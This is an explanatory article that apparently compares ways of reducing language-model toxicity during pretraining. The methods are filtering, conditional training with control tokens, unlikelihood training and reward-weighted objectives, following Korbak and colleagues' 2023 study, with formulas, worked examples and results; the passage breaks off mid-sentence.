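# Using human preferences during language model pretraining to reduce toxic output: filtering, conditional training and fine-tuning compared

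## What does it mean to use human preferences during pretraining?

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. Some of that writing contains insults and threats, so the model learns to produce them too. Developers have usually corrected this behavior after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Pretraining with human feedback adds a signal about which text people find acceptable during pretraining itself. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed the approach under that name in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* and compared several versions of it.

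### Why web text makes a model toxic

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining it receives a passage from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the probability of a whole text *x* of *n* tokens as a product of such predictions:

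$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position *i* and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Standard pretraining maximizes this product over the corpus, so it is also called maximum-likelihood training. To write new text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

The formula does not distinguish kind sentences from cruel ones. If a forum thread in the corpus continues "you are a complete" with an insult, the insult is the correct prediction, and training penalises any other. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), five models produced toxic text even without a prompt. Within 100 attempts, each could be expected to produce at least one text that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within 1,000 attempts, most of the models passed 0.9.

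The amount of toxic text in the corpus seems to matter. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model on C4, a cleaned-up web corpus in which 0.6% of documents count as toxic, and set it beside OpenAI's GPT-2, whose training corpus contains 4.3%. Over 25 unprompted samples, the chance of at least one toxic text was 0.33 for GPT-2 and 0.16 for the C4 model. (The two models also differ in size and design, so the corpus may not explain the whole gap.)

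Pretraining produces a base model. Everything developers do afterwards to shape its behaviour is post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller amount of chosen text or feedback, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Korbak and colleagues question whether all correction should wait until post-training, because large models are quite resistant to forgetting what they learned in pretraining.

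### Whose preferences these are

People rarely rate pretraining text directly, because a corpus runs to billions of tokens and the worst of it can harm those who read it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) gives this harm as one reason for automatic scoring. Researchers therefore use a reward function, an automatic scorer that stands in for human judgement. For toxicity, the reward function is a classifier, a smaller model that learns from human ratings and then scores text that no person has rated.

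Most work on this subject uses one of two classifiers, Detoxify or Perspective API. The 2023 comparison used Detoxify, an open model from the company Unitary. Unitary trained the "unbiased" version on a dataset that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, published for a public competition. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the dataset as about 1.8 million comments from online forums, 8% of them toxic, which crowd workers sorted into "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". According to the model card of Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, each label combines the ratings of up to ten people. Perspective API is a free web service that Jigsaw has run since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 29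 filtered training data with it and 61 evaluated language models with it.

Both classifiers define toxicity in nearly the same way. A toxic comment is one that is rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect, and that would probably drive people out of the conversation. This definition is narrower than "harmful", and parts of it are open to dispute. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxic language evidently keeps some readers in the discussion. They also note that Jigsaw's raters could label a comment toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect on readers, while the published definition requires both.

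A toxicity score measures how confident the classifier is that a text is toxic, so a text scored 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one scored 0.6. Gehman and colleagues read Perspective's scores as probabilities, on the grounds that Jigsaw calibrates them. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half not. Toxic text is rare in any ordinary corpus, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such passages would offend a reader. The objection seems right, and if so, any fixed cut-off, including the usual 0.5, is a convention.

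The classifiers also make systematic mistakes. Unitary warns that Detoxify tends to mark swearing as toxic regardless of tone or intent, even in self-deprecating jokes. Perspective over-flags reclaimed slurs, mentions of minority identities and some minority dialects, and it misses hatred expressed politely. On ordinary text, the scores are still a fair guide. Three members of the RealToxicityPrompts team judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts.

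A harder problem arises when the same classifier scores the training text and grades the finished model. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify for both, and Welbl and colleagues used Perspective for both with their filtered models. An insult that the classifier cannot detect stays unmarked in the training text and goes uncounted when the model repeats it. A lower score therefore shows only that the model produces less of what that classifier detects. Human raters in Welbl and colleagues' study confirmed that toxicity fell on average, but they often disagreed with the high scores that remained after strong detoxification.

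### How researchers measure toxicity in a model

The simplest way to measure toxicity is to have the model generate samples without a prompt, score each one and take the average. Korbak and colleagues call this mean toxicity score the misalignment score and compute it over 4,096 samples. It measures how the model behaves when nobody steers it, and it is small because most samples are harmless.

RealToxicityPrompts tests how a model continues sentences written by other people. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored their toxicity with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are scarce, they sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0-to-1 toxicity scale. They then cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens long, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic and about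 77,000 are not.

The model being tested generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them for toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation is toxic (scores above 0.5).

A small invented example, with four prompts and five continuations instead of 25, shows how the two differ:

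| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Worst score | Any above 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.12, 0.31, 0.07, 0.44, 0.20 | 0.44 | no |
| C | 0.02, 0.04, 0.15, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.15 | no |
| D | 0.91, 0.55, 0.70, 0.13, 0.66 | 0.91 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.44 + 0.15 + 0.91) / 4 = 0.53. Toxicity probability is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The average of all twenty scores is only 0.26, and five of the twenty continuations (25%) are toxic.

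The benchmark's figures look much worse than an average over the same text because they are designed to describe the bad cases. They also grow with the number of attempts. Suppose a model writes something toxic once in every fifty continuations, whatever the prompt. Its toxicity probability over 25 continuations is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 0.40. Reading this as the share of outputs that are toxic would overstate that share by a factor of twenty.

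On the real benchmark, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.51 after non-toxic ones. Its toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, was 0.88 after toxic prompts and 0.48 after non-toxic ones.

These figures are hard to compare between papers because Jigsaw retrains Perspective and does not announce every change. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the benchmark's prompts in February 2023 and found fewer than 12,000 toxic ones, down from about 22,000. They also rescored text from the 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic outputs, although its text had not changed. A toxicity figure is comparable only with figures from the same classifier at about the same date. Rescoring with Perspective will soon be impossible, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement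 and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Detoxify is safer in this respect because anyone can keep a fixed copy, although Unitary warns that the copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives different results from the one in Unitary's own software library.

Another test set, ToxiGen, tests for hateful language that contains no slurs or profanity. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, showed the language model GPT-3 example sentences about a minority group, some benign and some hateful, and collected what it wrote next. They gathered 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half toxic and half benign, and 98.2% of them contain no slur or profanity. For about 14,000 of the statements, the team used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 towards sentences that the classifier would get wrong. Existing classifiers rated a remark that a group had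 been "bred to be good at sports" as harmless and flagged "racism is wrong" as toxic. The team built ToxiGen mainly to train better classifiers, but researchers also use its statements as prompts and score the continuations. If the classifier that scores them reacts mostly to swearwords, it will miss the hateful language without swearwords that ToxiGen is meant to provoke.

Some of the later evidence uses a different kind of measure, attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The tester sends requests that the model ought to refuse, often disguised or manipulative, and a human or another model decides whether each answer gives the requester what they wanted.

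Toxic wording is different from compliance with a harmful request. If a model writes a phishing email in courteous prose, its toxicity score will be close to zero even though the attack has succeeded. If it refuses with a swearword, the score rises even though the attack has failed. Hartmann and colleagues criticise papers that use a toxicity score to answer a question about the safety of language models. Similarly, showing that a method removes insults does not show that it makes a model refuse harmful requests.

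### Remove, label, or correct afterwards

A developer can use a scorer before, during or after pretraining. In document filtering, the developer scores every document before training, removes those that score worse than some threshold, and pretrains on the rest. Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a label in front of each piece to mark it as good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, each after its own label, and the user then asks for the good kind by starting the output with the good label. The usual alternative is to pretrain as normal and then fine-tune the base model with the same kind of feedback.

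Labelling was not new in 2023: Korbak and colleagues cite examples from 2017 onwards. One of them is CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that researchers at the software company Salesforce released in 2019. Keskar and colleagues put a "control code" in front of the training text to show where it came from, for instance Wikipedia, books, or product reviews with their star rating. In the formula above, each prediction now depends on the code *c* as well as on the earlier tokens:

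$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Changing the code then changes the kind of text the model writes. Given the opening "A knife" and the code for horror stories, CTRL wrote about a scream and a spider. Given the same opening and the code for reviews, it wrote about a satisfied customer and included a rating of 4.0. Conditional training for toxicity uses the same mechanism, but its codes indicate whether the text was judged toxic instead of where it came from.

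Early results with labels were mixed. Gehman and colleagues found that CTRL, when writing unprompted, was much less toxic under its Wikipedia code than under its web code. Most of that advantage disappeared with non-toxic prompts from the web, where the toxicity probability was 0.44 under the Wikipedia code and 0.50 under the web code. They also tried labelling toxicity itself, by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents that each began with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker. On non-toxic prompts, this lowered the toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.44, whereas further training on only non-toxic documents, without labels, lowered it to 0.23. However, the labels were introduced only after GPT-2 had finished pretraining, and each one covered a whole document.

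## How do filtering, conditional training and the other objectives work?

An objective is the quantity that training maximizes. Korbak and colleagues compared the standard objective with five alternatives, all of which use toxicity scores for the training text. Two are document filtering and conditional training. Unlikelihood training teaches the model to assign lower probability to sentences that score badly. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, which come from reinforcement learning, keep every sentence but change how much each one counts.

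### Standard pretraining

A document $x$ consists of sentences $x^1, x^2, \dots, x^{|x|}$, where $|x|$ is the number of sentences, and $x^i_j$ is token *j* of sentence *i*. The standard objective is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the document:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\le i}_{<j})$$

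Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $x^{\le i}_{<j}$ is all the text before the token in question. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation. The formula is the logarithm of the product of next-token probabilities from the previous section, written as a sum. Each term is zero if the model assigns the right token a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as that probability falls.

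This formula ignores toxicity. The alternatives use a reward $R(x^i)$ for each sentence, which is higher for more acceptable sentences. For toxicity, the reward is minus the probability Detoxify gives that the sentence is toxic. A sentence with a toxicity score of 0.9 has a reward of −0.9, and no reward can exceed 0. Korbak and colleagues scored sentences instead of whole documents because Detoxify was trained on short texts, mostly comments.

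### Document filtering

Filtering applies the standard objective to some documents and ignores the others. Write $s(x^i) = -R(x^i)$ for the toxicity score of a sentence and $\bar{s}(x)$ for the average over all the sentences in a document. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \bar{s}(x) < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *t* is the threshold, 0.00078 in the toxicity experiments. A document with an objective of zero has no effect on the model, so in practice the developer simply deletes it.

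The published formula reverses the sign, keeping a document if its average *reward* is above *t*. Taken literally, this would delete the whole corpus, because the paper lists *t* as a positive number and toxicity rewards are never above zero. The threshold is instead a ceiling on toxicity, as the published settings show. Hugging Face's *kejian/cpsc-debug10* is the model card of a variant with ten labels instead of two, from an account that also hosts several of the study's models. Its cut-offs rise from 0.00058 for the label "aligned" to 0.9992 for "misaligned", which only makes sense if low numbers are good. The documentation of the study's code, by Korbak and colleagues, likewise defines the misalignment score as the probability of toxicity.

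Every model in the comparison trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Filtering deletes documents, so the filtered model had to train on the remaining ones repeatedly to reach that total. Korbak and colleagues said in the comments under a forum post about the study that they had kept the best-scoring 25% of documents, which meant about four passes. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 0.83 billion tokens.

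The code's list of models calls this run "Filtering median", which suggests that half the text was kept. Both descriptions could be right. The ten cut-offs on the model card look like tenths of the distribution of sentence scores, and the fifth is 0.00078, the same as the filtering threshold. If so, half of all sentences score below the threshold, but far fewer than half of all documents do, because one or two bad sentences are enough to raise a document's average. This is a guess, and the paper describes the threshold as a percentile of document averages.

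### Conditional training

Conditional training changes the text and leaves the standard objective as it is. For toxicity, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Split every document into sentences with an automatic sentence splitter.
2. Score each sentence with Detoxify.
3. Compare the score with a threshold of 0.00056.
4. Put a control token in front of the sentence: the good token if the score is no higher than the threshold, the bad token if it is. Both are new entries in the model's vocabulary.
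5. Leave 1% of the sentences, chosen at random, without a token.
6. Pretrain on the resulting text in the ordinary way.
7. To generate text, start with the marker that separates documents, followed by the good token. From then on, set the probability of both control tokens to zero.

With $c^i$ for the control token of sentence *i*, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|})$$

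and the rules of probability split it into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i}) \Big]$$

The first part trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad, and the second trains it to write the sentence given that label.

Step 7 blocks the control tokens because a model that has learned to predict labels will also produce them. It might write one harmless sentence after the good token, then a bad token, and then the kind of sentence that follows bad tokens. This would happen often, because Korbak and colleagues gave the good token to only about the safest 5% of sentences and the bad token to the rest.

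Blocking both tokens leaves only the first sentence of a sample with a label, although samples run to 128 tokens and often contain several sentences. Only that label and the clean text already written after it can keep later sentences clean. For another task in the same study, writing tidy Python code, Korbak and colleagues blocked only the bad token, so the model could write a good token before each new line. They removed these tokens afterwards.

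The study left 1% of the text unlabelled because of how it measured general ability. One measure was how closely a model's predictions matched text written by GPT-3, and that text contains no control tokens. Such text would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on labelled sentences. Korbak and colleagues found that leaving out a few labels improved this measure slightly and barely changed toxicity. Their explanation, that the model gets used to unlabelled text, is a conjecture. The settings of a two-label run on Hugging Face confirm the 1% and the threshold of 0.00056. The ten-label variant drops 5% of its labels.

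The good token can go before or after a prompt. Korbak and colleagues put it before the prompt when they had another model attack theirs with hostile prompts. This can place a good token before an insult, a combination missing from the training text. In the ten-label variant's test on toxic prompts, the settings on Hugging Face put the label after the prompt. The label then doesn't misdescribe the prompt, but if the prompt breaks off mid-sentence, the label lands in a position where none appeared during training.

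### One toxic sentence in a clean document

Take a document of ten sentences. Nine of them have a toxicity score of 0.0003, and the tenth is an insult with a score of 0.9. The average is

$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{9 \times 0.0003 + 0.9}{10} \approx 0.09$$

This is more than a hundred times the filtering threshold of 0.00078, so filtering deletes all ten sentences. Conditional training keeps all ten, putting the bad token before the insult and the good token before the other nine.

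Even a sentence much milder than an insult can get a document removed. If nine sentences score 0.0003 each, the tenth has to score below about 0.005 to keep the average under the threshold. A tenth sentence with a Detoxify score of 0.01, meaning an estimated 99% chance of being harmless, would therefore remove the whole document. A document needs nearly 1,900 sentences scoring 0.0003 to include one that scores 0.9 and stay under the threshold. A long novel with one abusive line might therefore stay in the corpus, while a news article quoting the same line would be removed.

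The example makes conditional training look better than it usually would, because 0.0003 is an unusually low score. If the cut-offs of the ten-label variant are tenths of the distribution, the median sentence in the corpus scores about 0.0008, and nine sentences in ten score below about 0.01. Suppose that all ten sentences in the document are harmless and score 0.0007. Filtering keeps the document because the average is below 0.00078, but conditional training marks every sentence as bad because each score is above 0.00056.

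The bad token therefore marks any sentence outside the few percent that Detoxify rates safest, and most such sentences would offend nobody. The difference between scores of 0.0005 and 0.0007 is also too small to indicate much about offensiveness. It may well depend on a sentence's topic, length or style, in which case the good token would lead the model to produce a certain kind of prose as well as politer prose.

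Good sentences are also scarce, at 5% of the total. If they are about as long as the others, they contain about 170 million of the 3.32 billion tokens. A model trained on those alone would learn little. Conditional training depends on transfer, in which the model learns grammar and facts from sentences marked bad and uses them when it writes after the good token. In their forum post, Korbak and colleagues describe this as separating what a model learns from what it generates.

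### What the model learns from the labels

Bayes' rule shows what a perfectly trained model would do after the good token. Let *h* be the text so far and $x^i$ a possible next sentence. Then

$$p(x^i \mid \text{good}, h) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x^i, h) \; p(x^i \mid h)}{p(\text{good} \mid h)}$$

$p(x^i \mid h)$ is how often the sentence follows this text in the corpus, which is what standard pretraining learns. $p(\text{good} \mid x^i, h)$ is the chance that the sentence has the good label. Apart from the random 1%, it is one for sentences under the threshold and zero for the rest. The denominator, $p(\text{good} \mid h)$, is the share of good sentences among all those that could come next.

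Conditional training in effect removes the sentences that fail the test and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. If the passing sentences had a combined probability of 5%, each becomes twenty times as likely. A standard model can produce the same result if each sentence it generates is scored and discarded unless it passes, but at a pass rate of 5% this takes an average of twenty attempts per accepted sentence. Conditional training instead sorts the data once, before training.

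A small invented example has a heated forum thread as the text so far:

| Kind of next sentence | Share in the corpus | Share of these marked good | Share after the good token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral reply | 30% | 5% | 43% |
| Thanks | 10% | 20% | 57% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the total of all three products (0.035). The insults disappear, as intended. But thanks also rise from one sentence in ten to more than half, even though the neutral replies were not toxic either. With a threshold this strict, the good token also changes the mix of acceptable text.

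A real model only approximates this because its parameters and training text are limited. It may give insults a small probability after the good token, and in an unusual context it may fail to predict what a good sentence would look like.

Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), applies the same reading to alignment in general. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, meaning a starting belief about what text is likely, and human preferences as evidence that updates it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also fits this description, but Korbak and colleagues argue that after such training it is far less clear what the model has been conditioned on. With control tokens, the condition is explicitly that Detoxify scored the sentence below a known number.

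### The decision transformer

Conditional training resembles the decision transformer, a reinforcement learning method that Chen and colleagues published in 2021. The decision transformer is trained offline on recordings of past behaviour, each with a reward, and cannot try out actions during training. Many of the recordings show poor behaviour. The model learns to predict the recorded actions from the situation and the reward. To get good behaviour, the user enters a high reward, and the model predicts the action that would go with it.

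Conditional training resembles reinforcement learning from recorded actions and their rewards. The corpus corresponds to the recording, the text so far to the situation, and the next sentence to the action. A control token with two possible values replaces the numerical reward. In both methods, the model learns from bad examples without having to imitate them later, because each example is labelled with how good it was.

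Neither method searches for the highest possible reward, which Korbak and colleagues see as a safety advantage. They compare conditional training to quantilization, a proposal for AI systems to choose at random among, say, the best 5% of ordinary actions instead of always taking the best one. A system that maximises a classifier's score tends to find text that exploits the classifier's mistakes. A model that imitates the safest 5% of web sentences is not rewarded for going beyond that threshold. The training text is also fixed in advance, so the model cannot influence what it learns from. The forum post offers these arguments as hypotheses, which the experiments did not test directly. The arguments also apply only to deliberate exploitation of the classifier, not to insults that it misses.

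One drawback of the labels is that the model can still write toxic text, and anyone who can set the control token can ask for it. In the forum discussion, Korbak and colleagues reported that their models tend to produce toxic text after the bad token, but not always, because so much harmless text has that label. One reader suggested deleting the bad token from the vocabulary and the parameters before release, which would make the bad mode harder to trigger but leave the knowledge behind it in the model. Another suggestion was to replace half of the bad text with random noise to make the bad mode useless. Readers guessed that this would also damage the good mode, since it relies on what the model learns from text marked bad.

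### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training needs no labels. It applies the standard objective to sentences below the threshold and reverses it for the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\, s(x^i) < t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \; + \; \alpha \sum_{i:\, s(x^i) \ge t} \; \sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\le i}_{<j})\big)$$

The first sum covers the acceptable sentences and the second covers the unacceptable ones. In the second sum, $1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid \dots)$ is the total probability that the model gives to all tokens other than the one in the text. Training increases this, so the model learns to give less probability to the tokens in unacceptable sentences. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second sum. For toxicity, $\alpha$ was 1 and the threshold was 0.00078.

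The penalty grows with the probability the model assigns to the unwanted token. If the model gives the next token of an insult a probability of 0.9, the term is log(0.1), or about −2.3. If it gives the token a probability of 0.01, the term is log(0.99), or about −0.01. The method therefore mainly penalizes bad text that the model is already likely to produce.

However, unlikelihood training penalises every token in the sentence, including commas and the word "the". Models often predict these tokens with the most confidence, so they can receive the largest penalties. The method may also penalise far too many sentences. If 0.00078 is the median sentence score, about half the corpus trains the model to predict a word other than the one that comes next. This is consistent with the 2023 comparison, in which unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but did badly on a test of predicting the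 last word of a passage.

### Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression has no threshold. It multiplies the standard objective for each sentence by a weight that depends on the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \, \exp\big(R(x^i)/\beta\big)$$

The number $\beta$ controls how quickly a sentence's weight falls as its toxicity rises. Korbak and colleagues used $\beta = 1$ for toxicity. Rewards lie between −1 and 0, so a perfectly harmless sentence has a weight of exp(0) = 1, and the most toxic sentence possible has a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37. Training therefore still pushes the model to imitate even the most toxic text, with about 37% of the weight given to harmless text.

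This limits what the method can achieve. A perfectly trained model would reproduce the corpus with each sentence's frequency multiplied by its weight, then rescaled. If 1% of the next sentences in some context are toxic, with a reward of −1, their share falls to about 0.37%. If 90% are toxic, their share only falls to 77%. A perfect conditional model would reduce both shares to zero, as long as each context has at least a few good sentences.

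With a smaller $\beta$, such as 0.1, the weight of the most toxic sentence would be exp(−10), about 0.00005, which nearly removes it from training. Korbak and colleagues tried several settings and chose among them by the toxicity of the samples and the match with GPT-3's text. So the small reductions in toxicity from this method are evidence about $\beta = 1$ more than about reward weighting in general.

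Advantage-weighted regression weights individual tokens, by comparing the reward with what the model expected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \sum_{i,\,j} \Big[ \alpha \, e^{A(x^i_j)/\beta} \, \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\le i}_{<j}) \; - \; (1-\alpha) \big(R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)\big)^2 \Big]$$

The sum runs over every token of every sentence, and $V_\theta(x^i_j)$ is a forecast, made at each token, of the whole sentence's reward. The forecast comes from a small extra output layer on the language model and otherwise uses the model's own parameters. The advantage, $A(x^i_j) = R(x^i) - V_\theta(x^i_j)$, is how far the sentence's reward exceeds the forecast. The second half of the formula trains the forecast by penalising its squared error, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two halves. For toxicity, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $\beta$ was 1. In Korbak and colleagues' code, reward-weighted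 regression is the special case $\alpha = 1$, which turns off forecast training.

If a sentence has a reward of −0.9, the forecast at its first word might be −0.01, because nothing yet suggests an insult. The advantage is then −0.89 and the weight is 0.41. Once the slur has appeared, the forecast might drop to −0.85. The advantage is then −0.05, and the rest of the insult trains the model at 95% of full strength. The method therefore gives less weight to the words that make a sentence toxic than to the words that follow. But where the forecast already predicts abuse, the model learns it almost as readily as under standard pretraining. Sentences that turn out milder than the forecast get a weight above 1, up to about 2.7.

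The six objectives treat the ten-sentence document as follows:

| Objective | Nine sentences at 0.0003 | One sentence at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard pretraining | Full weight | Full weight |
| Document filtering | Deleted | Deleted |
| Conditional training | Full weight, after the good token | Full weight, after the bad token |
| Unlikelihood training | Full weight | Made less likely |
| Reward-weighted regression | Weight 0.9997 | Weight 0.41 |
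| Advantage-weighted regression | Weight close to 1 | Weight about 0.41 at first, close to 1 after the slur |

### What it costs to score the corpus

All five alternatives require a score for every sentence before training starts. The usual rule of thumb is that a model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and about 6 to train on it, because training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If the scorer has $N_s$ parameters and the model $N_m$, and both read the same text once, scoring costs this fraction of the training:

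$$\frac{2 N_s}{6 N_m} = \frac{N_s}{3 N_m}$$

The version of Detoxify in the 2023 comparison has about 124 million parameters, the same as the language models that it scored text for. Some other combinations are much cheaper, and one is much more expensive:

| Scorer | Model in training | Scoring as a share of training cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 124 million | 33% |
| 124 million | 1.7 billion | 2.4% |
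| 124 million | 70 billion | 0.06% |
| 7 billion | 70 billion | 3.3% |
| 7 billion | 1.7 billion | 137% |

Scoring the corpus takes negligible compute when the model is large and the classifier is small. It takes substantial compute when the scorer is itself a large language model, perhaps chosen to judge subtler things than rudeness. Running a 7-billion-parameter judge over the corpus takes more compute than training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it. One reader of the forum post estimated that scoring the text with a model of the previous generation would take about 10% of the compute used for training. By the rule above, that corresponds to a scorer with 30% of the new model's parameters.

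Korbak and colleagues expect the share to be low in practice, because developers can use small scorers and run them at reduced numerical precision. They also point to Google's PaLM 2, whose developers got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining text. In the forum discussion, Korbak and colleagues add that a developer can score the text once and reuse the scores in every later training run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has to score new text each time, because the model writes that text during training. However, pretraining with feedback typically needs many more scores, because it scores the whole corpus.

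Filtering requires more scoring if the developer wants fresh text instead of repeated text. If only a quarter of the documents are kept, the developer must score four tokens for each token of training text, so every percentage in the table quadruples. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a scorer the size of Detoxify, this is still only about 0.24%, and finding four times as much text is likely to be harder than scoring it. Conditional training uses all the text, but its labels take up 4 to 5% of the token budget if each sentence has one label and is 20 to 25 tokens long.

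## How much toxicity did each method remove in the 2023 comparison, and at what cost?

Conditional training removed the most toxicity, with a mean toxicity score of 0.0011 compared with 0.0141 for standard pretraining. The model lost little or no general ability on Korbak and colleagues' tests. Filtering came second. Unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity a lot, but it badly hurt accuracy on a reading test, and the two reward-weighted methods achieved little. These results come from very small models, and the classifier that scored their output had also scored their training text.

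### How the experiment worked

All the models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters, and started from random parameters. They trained on 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public corpus, totaling 3.32 billion tokens, or about 27 per parameter. Korbak and colleagues chose that amount based on published scaling laws, which estimate how best to divide computing power between model size and data.

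The team tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method. They also chose settings such as thresholds based on toxicity and similarity to GPT-3, so the results on those two measures may be slightly too favorable.

Each model then generated 4,096 samples without a prompt, each between 10 and 128 tokens long. The sampling temperature of 0.7 made likely tokens even more likely, and the top-p of 0.9 excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Detoxify scored each sample as a whole instead of sentence by sentence.

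### How far toxicity fell

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 for the standard model to 0.0011. If ordinary harmless text scores about 0.0008, as the median sentence in the corpus seems to, the conditional model's average is not far above that of harmless text. The scores of the standard model's 4,096 samples add up to about 58, so at most 115 of them can have scored above 0.5. The conditional model's scores add up to about 4.5 over the same number of samples, so at most 9 can have scored above 0.5.

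The exact ratio is uncertain because so few samples were toxic. One more sample scoring 1 would raise the conditional model's average by more than a fifth. Korbak and colleagues also list only one released model per method for this task, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as 58 to 4.5.

For the other four methods, Korbak and colleagues published the toxicity scores only as plots and described them in words. Filtering had the second-lowest score. Unlikelihood training came next, with a large reduction, while reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression improved on standard pretraining "only slightly". Korbak and colleagues also write that all five methods reduced undesirable content significantly, which is hard to reconcile with "only slightly". A small improvement is unsurprising for reward weighting, because the chosen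 settings still gave the most toxic sentences 37% of the normal weight. If toxic text kept 37% of its share, the mean score would still be about 0.005.

Filtering removed whole documents, whereas conditional training labelled individual sentences, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of labelling text instead of removing it. Korbak calls this "an unfortunate mismatch" in a footnote to his thesis, and explains that removing single sentences would have required further changes so that the model could still write full documents.

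A low average can hide rare but very bad samples, so the team also looked at the worst cases. They plotted the scores of 10,240 samples per model, the expected maximum over 25 samples, and the share of samples above a threshold. The roughly tenfold reductions held on these measures too, and conditional training shifted the toxic end of the distribution furthest. This fits the averages, because the expected maximum over 25 samples cannot exceed 25 times the mean. That limit is 0.35 for the standard model and about 0.03 for the conditional model.

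Even 10,240 samples provide little information about very rare failures. If none of them were toxic, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 3,400. At that rate, a service that generated a million texts a day would produce about 300 toxic ones.

Toxicity scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, with no clear sign of levelling off. Korbak and colleagues suggest that more training data would lower them further. In their forum post, they compare the curves to a power law, in which each halving of the score requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If the first halving took four times as much text, the second would take sixteen times the original amount. The mean score also has little room left to fall, because even the safest tenth of sentences in the corpus seem to score up to about 0.0006, so further progress would have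 to be measured by rare failures.

Training on more data is also different from training a larger model. GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 1,400 times as many parameters as these models. When a reader asked whether the results would change with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues replied that they were not sure, but that the improvement with more data might be weak evidence for improvement with model size.

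### Distance from GPT-3

A model could avoid toxic text by writing nonsense, so the team needed a measure of general ability. Their main one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from GPT-3's. They had GPT-3 write $N = 4{,}096$ texts of up to 64 tokens and calculated

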